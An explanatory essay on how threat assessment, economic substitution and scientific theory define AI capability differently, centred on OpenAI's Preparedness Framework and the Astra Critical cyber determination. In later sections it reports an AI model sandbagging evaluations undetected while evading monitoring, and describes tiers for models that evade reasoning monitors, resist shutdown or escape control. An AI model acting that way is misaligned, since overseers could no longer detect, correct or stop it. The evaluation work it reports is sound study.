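# How the purpose behind a definition of AI capability shapes what evaluations measure

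## What a capability claim says and how it becomes a test score

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as translate a contract, find a flaw in a program or talk a stranger into giving money. Developers, governments and researchers use evaluations to try to establish which capabilities a system has. They give the system tasks, score its output and draw a conclusion from the scores. A benchmark is a reusable evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to respond to whatever a user types.

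People want to know about AI capabilities for different reasons. A government may fear that a model could help someone build a weapon. An employer may want to know whether it could do a job, and a psychologist may want to know what kind of ability produces its answers. They all use the word "capability", but they would not all run the same test. It is an open question how far the purpose behind a definition determines what a test measures, because other factors also influence test design, above all money and ease of grading.

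### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when given a task and adequate means, whereas a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in similar words in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, and cite the EU's AI Code of Practice among the sources that recommend considering propensities.

A model can easily have a capability without the propensity to use it. For example, it may be able to write an excellent begging letter but decline whenever the charity looks fake. The refusal is evidence about its propensity, not about how good the letter would have been. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, so its low score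 can be mistaken for a lack of skill.

They also distinguish capabilities from propensities formally. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which have average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and one that isn't risk-averse enough takes the 1% chance, but neither failure is due to poor arithmetic. In tests on six families of models, they predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

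Methods for measuring propensities are still new. Romero and colleagues had one model write test items for 28 propensities and a second model rate the items without seeing the intended answer range. The second model's ratings matched the intended range exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items.

A failed test looks the same whatever caused the failure. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that a benchmark score cannot distinguish inability from a failure to attempt the task as the tester intended, and that safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it. A capability claim therefore needs some explanation of what it means for a system to be able to do a task it failed.

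### What "can" means

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional: to say that a person can do something is to say that she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin applied this idea to AI models, and Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, takes a similar view. Roughly, a model can do X if, under some conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, a choice of settings), it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output aims at X, which does not imply that the model has a will.

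We can test the clause by varying the request. The output should change when something that matters to X changes, but not when only the wording changes. Suppose a model writes an excellent appeal for a flood charity, then writes nearly the same appeal for a charity that trains guide dogs. It is probably reproducing a letter from its training data, so the first appeal is poor evidence that it can write appeals.

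This account sets refusals aside and excludes lucky successes, which is most of what a definition of capability needs to do. But it faces an old objection from Lehrer and Chisholm. A man terrified of spiders might easily pick one up if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) sets out to explain why this objection has force. The AI counterpart is a model that no prompt could get to attempt a harmful task. For someone assessing a threat, the sensible answer to whether the model still has the capability depends on what else an attacker could do. If a little fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would bring the attempts back, it is more cautious to count the capability as present.

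A rival account ties the claim to a stated domain of inputs. In the version that Anwar and colleagues describe, a model has a capability over a domain if its outputs closely match the correct ones everywhere in that domain. For example, the capability might be addition and the domain whole numbers below a thousand. The advantage of this account is that anyone claiming a capability has to state which inputs the claim covers. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a similar but statistical definition. For a fixed distribution of questions and a fixed distribution of prompts, the capability is present if the average score over both stays significantly above a baseline, even under small rewordings.

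Averaging across prompts can change whether a model counts as capable. Suppose one prompt gets 90% of the answers right and nine others get 5% each, for a mean of 13.5%. Under the conditional account, the model can do the task because one good prompt is enough. Under the averaging account, if the baseline is 20%, it can't. An attacker needs only the one good prompt, while a customer who types whatever comes to mind will see results closer to the average.

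One can also look for the capability inside the network. On this view, a model can add if it contains a circuit (a connected part of its computation) that performs addition, even if that circuit never becomes active. Looking inside the network would be the best way to show that a capability is absent, which no amount of prompting can prove. But Anwar and colleagues report technical obstacles to doing this. They also mention a statistical account from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, in which capabilities are hidden factors that explain why systems' scores differ.

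Anyone who infers capability from behaviour depends on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools, training and effort to bring out a system's best performance. Too little elicitation makes a test understate what the system can do, while too much may give the system an ability it didn't have. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model that can add, and that learns to multiply from a prompt explaining how to build multiplication from additions. They leave open whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one. The answer hardly matters for threat assessment, because an attacker could paste in the same explanation. It does matter to a scientist studying what the model could already do, who could mistake a skill taught by the prompt for one the model already had.

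### Three purposes and five choices

Threat assessment starts from a harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno asks how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harmful outcome. He compares the money, skill and materials the actor already has to rungs on a ladder, and the model matters for the rungs it adds. An evaluator therefore has to name the outcome, the actor and the bottleneck the model eases, and say which human and physical obstacles remain. Evaluators call this description of the path from capability to harm a threat model. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the AI system than with the other resources they have.

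Under a definition based on economic substitution, a system is capable if someone would buy its output instead of paying a person to do the work. A system can meet this standard by being cheaper or faster, even if it doesn't resemble a human mind at all.

A scientific theory of ability treats test answers as evidence of an underlying property of the system. Burden illustrates this with mazes. The percentage of mazes that a system solves depends on the mazes as much as on the system, because a tester can raise it by adding easy ones. The size of the largest maze that the system reliably solves is a better candidate for a property of the system, since it should stay the same when the mix of mazes changes.

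Whatever their purpose, testers must settle five things before they can reach a verdict: which tasks to set, which group of people to compare the system with, how much elicitation to apply, what counts as success, and how to combine the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides the process more finely, but most of its parts fall under one of these five. Purpose can matter even before testers make these choices. The paper's definition of capability evaluation excludes studies of what people achieve with an AI system's help, such as uplift trials, so anyone who adopted it for threat assessment would rule out some of the most direct evidence.

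### A hundred fundraising letters

In a hypothetical test, a tester gives a model 100 short descriptions of possible donors and uses the same plain prompt to request a fundraising letter to each. The descriptions come in 50 pairs that differ in a single fact, such as whether the donor has lost a parent to the disease the charity addresses. A hundred volunteers who fit the descriptions each read one letter and decide whether to donate $50 that the tester has given them, and six of them donate it.

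The threat assessor is considering a fraudster with a fake charity, who would otherwise send a form letter that gets money from one reader in a hundred. The model's letters add five payments per hundred. A fraudster could generate 100,000 letters for very little, and they would bring in 5,000 extra payments, or $250,000. If the policy threshold is $100,000 of extra loss, the capability exceeds it, even though 94 of the 100 letters failed. But with only 100 readers, the 95% confidence interval for the true response rate runs from about 2% to about 13%, and at the bottom of that range the extra loss is about $60,000, which is below the threshold.

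A real charity, as a client, would instead compare each of the same letters with one by a professional fundraiser, without knowing which is which. Suppose it prefers the model's letter 38 times, the professional's 52 times, and neither 10 times. The model's letters then match or beat the professional's in 48 of 100 comparisons, which falls just short if the standard is at least half.

The psychologist asks trained graders to assess the letters for verbal and social ability. They judge 97 letters to be as fluent and well organised as a well-educated adult's. When they compare the letters within each pair, they find that the appeal changes to suit the changed fact in only 20 of the 50 pairs, compared with 45 for educated adults. The letters are therefore good evidence of writing skill but weak evidence of social understanding.

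| Choice | Threat assessment | Economic substitution | Scientific theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Letters a fraudster would send | Letters a client would buy | Letters as one sample of verbal and social tasks |
| Reference group | A fraudster with a form letter | A professional fundraiser | Well-educated adults |
| Elicitation | As much as a fraudster could manage | What an ordinary client would do | The same for every system, with no coaching |
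| Success | The reader pays | The client likes the letter at least as well | Fluent prose; an appeal that fits the changed fact |
| Combined verdict | $250,000 of extra loss: over the line | 48%: just short | 97 of 100 for writing, 20 of 50 for social understanding |

The result depends heavily on the reference group. If the professional's letters would have drawn eight payments per hundred, a threat assessor who compared the model with the professional would have found no uplift. The result also depends on elicitation, since one plain prompt is roughly what a client would use, but much less than a determined fraudster would try.

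### The same disagreement over general intelligence

Something similar happens with real systems in arguments over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted prominent definitions by their "unit of achievement", or what each one counts. The units were performance on tasks, substitution for paid labour, a place on a graded scale of capability, a profile of mental abilities, and efficiency at learning new skills. A further position is to name no unit.

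Aguilera Briones then tested one claim against each definition, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass under the performance definition, given a favourable choice of tasks. It was undecided under the labour definition because evidence about jobs was lacking. Google DeepMind had placed the leading models at "Emerging", the first level of its graded scale. The claim failed under both the ability profile and the learning-efficiency definition.

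One author chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the demonstration, with no second rater. The evidence about the systems dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. Sorting definitions by what they count also makes some divergence likely from the start. Aguilera Briones tried another grouping, but concedes that it kept the same underlying distinction between output and capacity. Still, the central result doesn't depend on fine scoring, because evidence about jobs differs from evidence about memory no matter who rates it.

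Aguilera Briones also argues that the best definition depends on its use. False alarms can be acceptable when a definition triggers protective measures, but not when it settles a contract.

### Validity, and a rival explanation

Different verdicts don't necessarily mean that any of the tests is bad. Each score should be judged by whether it supports the specific claim based on it. Psychologists call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Validity depends on who takes the test as well as on the test itself. Burden imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test that works well on people. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read.

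Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, separates three kinds of evidence of validity. Content validity is the extent to which the test covers the whole capability rather than an "easily measurable subset". Criterion validity is the extent to which the score correlates with an outside result that matters, such as performance in real use. Convergent and discriminant evidence shows whether the score rises and falls with measures of related things and not with measures of unrelated ones. The fundraising letters are open to doubt on both content and criterion validity. A hundred letters of one type sample only a small part of verbal ability, and they leave out most of what a fraudster needs, such as a mailing list and a way to collect the money. How volunteers give away money that a tester has just handed them may be a poor predictor of how real victims behave. The client's verdict is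 also doubtful evidence, because a charity can like a letter that raises nothing.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that divides measurement into four stages: a background concept with all its competing meanings, a systematised concept, a measurement instrument, and the measurements themselves. Purpose clearly helps determine the systematised concept. But the design of the instrument has another plausible explanation, which is that testers choose tasks that are cheap to run and easy to grade, whatever they set out to measure.

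The best evidence for the rival explanation, that convenience shapes what evaluations measure, comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the key, was used in 81.3% of them and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Designers took all their items from readily available datasets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of their items in another 27.0%. Most designers also lacked a settled concept that could have overruled convenience, since 78.2% offered a definition but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity.

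These figures describe papers at machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. Academics on small budgets have good reason to prefer an answer key, but a government testing for weapons risk may choose differently. When two reviewers read the same paper, their judgements were only moderately consistent. Exact matching can also be the right choice regardless of budget, as it is for arithmetic.

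Ease of grading may affect what models learn as well as what tests measure. CSIS notes that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, coding above all, and that this is one reason cyber capabilities have advanced faster than biological ones. A test of hacking might therefore dominate the results partly because hacking is easy to grade and partly because easy grading has made models good at it.

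The two explanations predict different tests. If cost and ease of grading determine test design, tests built for threat assessment, economic substitution and scientific theory should drift towards the same short tasks with answer keys, regardless of how they define capability. If purpose determines it, testers should be willing to pay for slow and awkward grading where their purpose requires it, such as running trials with human novices or having professionals compare finished work.

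## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and capability defined by severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the policy the company uses to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. The framework is almost purely threat assessment. OpenAI starts from a kind of catastrophe, identifies the capabilities that could cause it, and only then looks for tests.

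By "severe harm", OpenAI means something that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The fraudster with the fake charity, who gained an extra $250,000 from model-written letters, would have to repeat the scheme 800,000 times to do $200 billion of damage. OpenAI deals with smaller harms through other policies. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal explained that the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

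### The five criteria

OpenAI calls a capability a "tracked category", and measures it before each major deployment, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in this area ends in severe harm.
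- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that type of actor using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it after the triggering event.

The list in version 2 has three capabilities: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it judged that the risks of persuasion don't fit the criteria.

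The "net new" criterion uses a fixed date, 2021, as its baseline. If OpenAI instead compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small steps could add up to a large danger without any single step counting as new. OpenAI may, however, relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

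Four of the criteria describe the harm. "Measurable" is the odd one out, because it depends on what testers are able to do.

### High and Critical thresholds

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a meaningful risk of severe harm through a new kind of route with no ready precedent. It needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

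| Category | High | Critical | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | At High, a novice with unlimited use of the tools of 2021; at Critical, an expert |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No person: the standard is how well defended the target is |
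| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research agent, or produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | OpenAI's own researchers and their pace in 2024 |

The comparisons follow from the threat models. At the High level in biology, OpenAI worries that more people could carry out known kinds of attack, so it asks whether a model could help novices. At the Critical level, it worries about a new kind of threat, so it asks whether a model could help experts. For self-improvement, the danger is that OpenAI's research advances faster than its ability to oversee the results, so the natural baseline is its research before the speed-up.

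The cybersecurity thresholds specify no human reference group or date, which makes them harder to apply consistently because what counts as a hardened target changes as defenders improve. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold vague and, more seriously, objects that AI might enormously boost human hackers well before it automates their work. A threshold based on automation might miss that boost, while one based on uplift, like the threshold for biology, would capture it.

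### From a threshold to a score

OpenAI tries to measure what the attacker in its threat model could get an AI model to do. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it would also consider fine-tuning, since attackers could then fine-tune the model themselves. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

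Where refusals remain, OpenAI counts them as successes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge on which Astra scored 63% as graded and 90% with refusals counted as correct. The score that would suggest High capability was 80%, so Astra reached it only because of the adjustment. The 90% figure probably overestimates what Astra knows, because Astra would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. But counting refusals as correct is a reasonable way to get an upper bound, which is what a threat assessor wants.

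OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If it needs more evidence after these tests, OpenAI can commission "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

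Convenience shapes the automated tests. OpenAI says it needs evaluations that scale because it now releases models more often. The High threshold concerns help to novices, but all four routine biology tests used for Astra set their indicative thresholds by the performance of experts. Answering questions as well as a virologist isn't the same as helping a beginner. OpenAI's threat model explains why the tests are about laboratory troubleshooting, which OpenAI believes is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice, but the question-and-answer format has more to do with speed and cost.

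### Whether "measurable" is circular

OpenAI put five more capabilities into "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. The general reason it gives for leaving a capability there is either that nobody can measure it rigorously without more research and threat modelling, or that it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers.

Two of the five categories concern independent action. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI says it does not track either because the threat models for them are not yet mature enough.

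OpenAI leaves nuclear and radiological capability untracked for a different reason. The expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, and there are large physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material, so OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

The remaining two are sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than under real conditions, and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it. OpenAI gives no separate reason for these, but both fit its description of capabilities that do harm indirectly. It also defines both as an "ability and propensity", so a test of ability alone would cover only half of the definition.

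This arrangement looks circular. OpenAI doesn't track a danger that lacks a good test, and if a danger isn't tracked, no threshold requires anyone to keep testing for it. Money and attention then go to the dangers that already have tests, and the others stay hard to measure.

OpenAI's requirement that a tracked capability be measurable isn't logically circular, since OpenAI never infers that an unmeasured capability is harmless. It also requires only that OpenAI *can* construct a test, not that one already exists. The requirement has a good reason behind it, because crossing the Critical threshold can stop a model's development, and a threshold that nobody could measure would either never trigger or trigger whenever someone felt uneasy. Research categories are supposed to cover capabilities that don't yet qualify for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and rigorous evaluations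 for these categories and may later promote them to tracked status.

The record since April 2025 gives some support to both sides. OpenAI has tested for sandbagging, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. So OpenAI can test for a capability without tracking it. But in September 2026, almost seventeen months after version 2 appeared, OpenAI was still assigning Astra levels in only the original three categories and had promoted none of the other five.

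Whether OpenAI has kept enough staff on this work is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

The reply is weakest in the nuclear case, because a private company can't solve the problem by investing more. Few capabilities could be more relevant to severe harm, yet secrecy prevents OpenAI from building an adequate test, so secrecy rather than purpose largely decides what gets measured.

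### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations that were only a few days old. OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls, and extended its monitoring for risky actions to every use of Astra as an agent.

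OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, gave a firmer verdict that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level in any category.

Some of the benchmark evidence was weaker than it looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

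OpenAI also gave Astra two widely used and well-protected targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to find a way to break into them on its own. The company's security experts supervised but could not suggest ideas or steer the research, because the threshold specifies "without human intervention". OpenAI notes that this is an artificial way to use the model, since people normally do such work together with it. An employer measuring the same skill would have no reason to stop its staff from helping.

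Astra succeeded against both targets. It took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

Two products do not amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for OpenAI, tested Astra on a wider range of real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included attacks on phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge at the highest level of difficulty. OpenAI's own experts therefore provided evidence about hardened systems, and Irregular provided evidence about many systems, but no published test covers the whole phrase.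 The determination was a judgement from several kinds of evidence, which the framework provides for.

### An outside check

A model also meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published results relevant to this condition in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. The institute didn't plant any weaknesses in the network, so a model couldn't succeed just by finding one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security firm helped to build the network and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

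GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Cost matters in a threat assessment because OpenAI's "net new" criterion includes harms that were possible before but cost more.

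The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which is appropriate for measuring capability, but the results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Companies with active defenders would be harder to attack, but how much harder is unknown.

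There is also only one network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on that network starts at about 74%. A hundred more runs there would not show how the model would do on a differently designed network.

Still, this supports OpenAI's determination better than another of its own benchmarks would have. The institute chose the task, and the two models OpenAI rated Critical succeeded, while the one it rated High failed every time. The institute also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which is relevant to whether their strategies were novel. It concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models. But the results appeared three months after the first Astra's release, so they could not have informed OpenAI's decision.

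### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

OpenAI acted on August 7 without claiming that Astra had the capability. In threat assessment, acting can be the right decision even if the capability is probably absent, because failing to act on a real capability can be much worse than acting on one that isn't there.

Suppose that, without precautions, a model with the capability would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $200 million, and that precautions costing $20 million would prevent the loss entirely. Precautions are then worth their cost if the probability that the model has the capability is above 10%, because 10% of $200 million is $20 million. At 20%, OpenAI should take them, even though the model probably lacks the capability. These numbers are invented, but the break-even probability will be low whenever the expected loss if the model has the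 capability is much greater than the cost of precautions.

A scientist who announced that Astra had the capability when the probability was only 20% would most likely be wrong. Publishing "we cannot rule out that Astra has this capability" as a finding would not help either, because the phrase describes the state of the evidence rather than the model. It is easiest to defend when there is hardly any evidence, and a team that had run no tests could truthfully apply it to every model. A scientific claim about an ability needs a test that the model could have failed, and some account of what passing it implies about other tasks.

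The phrase also needs a limit in threat assessment, because OpenAI treats every capability test as a lower bound. Taken strictly, this would mean that no test result could rule out a capability and every model would need the strongest safeguards. OpenAI avoids this by using indicative thresholds. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If it scores above them, the group can act before the capability is proven. For example, OpenAI treated Astra's biological capability as High "precautionarily" while acknowledging that laboratory studies might later change that assessment. The August 7 statement was informative because OpenAI again had strong preliminary results, not merely a lack of proof.

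### Google DeepMind's levels, and the revision OpenAI promised

AI developers commonly define capability by harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies and identifies capability thresholds as a common element.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. This is close to OpenAI's approach, since both companies identify the danger before deciding what to test. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner. The term "tracked" can confuse readers because OpenAI uses it for its most serious concerns, while Google DeepMind uses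 it for levels below its critical ones.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework had gone the other way, removing the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in the company's operations. An extra level is useful as a warning, but it also means more tests to run and more thresholds to justify. Two companies with the same purpose can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it. They also disagree about which dangers to include. Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. At both companies, much depends on who applies the definitions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

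OpenAI plans to revise its framework. In version 2, it expected to do so before any of its models reached a Critical level, and it committed to halting development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision that would bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. The announcement named no new capability to track. OpenAI later set out the safeguards it considered necessary for Astra in *Path to Astra*, and released the model two days after that. The company appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December, so version 2 and its three tracked categories remain in place.

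## Persuasion, dropped from one OpenAI framework and listed in another

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It graded a model by the kind of human persuasion the model could mass-produce. Strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes people a lot of effort, such as a long conversation on a doorstep, but a model can produce anything up to its own level for almost nothing. OpenAI set four levels:

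- Low: as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: as persuasive as typical human content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person.
- High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI didn't define but thought could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

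OpenAI could not release a model whose risk stayed above Medium after safeguards, or keep developing one whose risk stayed at Critical. The company admitted the levels were speculative.

In version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion without even making it a research category. The 2023 category had included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Version 2 still mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards. Most of what OpenAI removed was mass influence, such as propaganda and election interference.

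### A second framework, written for regulators

Thirteen months later, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework brings back mass influence under harmful manipulation, one of its four "systemic risks". OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.

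| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own rules for the most serious risks | Compliance with Californian and EU rules |
| Severity bar | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
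| Levels | High and Critical for all three | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation, which has none |
| Tests promised before release | Automated tests in every tracked category, with deeper studies where needed | Automated tests of whether a model has reached a new tier |

The second severity bar is far lower, at $1 billion instead of $200 billion and 51 deaths instead of thousands. Yet the new policy's upper two tiers for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI added a tier below them but didn't work out afresh how capable a model must be to contribute to harm on this smaller scale. It probably reused the thresholds because it already had tests for them.

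The lower bar doesn't explain why manipulation is on the list either, since propaganda could swing an election without killing anyone or destroying property. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI took its list from the regulations. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion match California's law, and the EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as one of its risks. The Code was still a draft when OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that some Members of the European Parliament were complaining that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

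The change of purpose changed the list of risks, but it didn't produce a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI's promised tests look for signs that a model has reached a new tier, so they can't be applied to manipulation, which has no tiers. OpenAI also estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It calls that approach "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. It has committed to reviewing the whole policy at least once a year.

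### Loss of control has tiers

A new and uncertain subject can still have tiers, as OpenAI's treatment of loss of control shows. This is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three tiers:

- Tier 1: the model reliably completes complex tasks of many steps, but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily.
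- Tier 2: the model has about as much impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern AI self-improvement. Several of the abilities they describe, such as long autonomous work and evading oversight, are research categories without thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The regulatory document therefore goes further on loss of control than the framework does. OpenAI wrote rough tiers for a model that hides its reasoning, so it could have written them for persuasion too, especially since it had published four persuasion tiers in 2023.

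The difference seems to be when OpenAI thinks it should intervene. It says that many manipulation risks are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating the model beforehand, but it doesn't say this about loss of control.

### The case for monitoring

OpenAI gave several reasons for removing persuasion in version 2. Its rules for model behaviour already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. The company argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work with C2PA, which develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

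OpenAI also judged that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for tracking, but it didn't say which ones persuasion fails. Persuasion may fail the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because opinions usually change slowly enough for opponents to respond. It may also fail on severity, since few influence campaigns could plausibly kill thousands of people.

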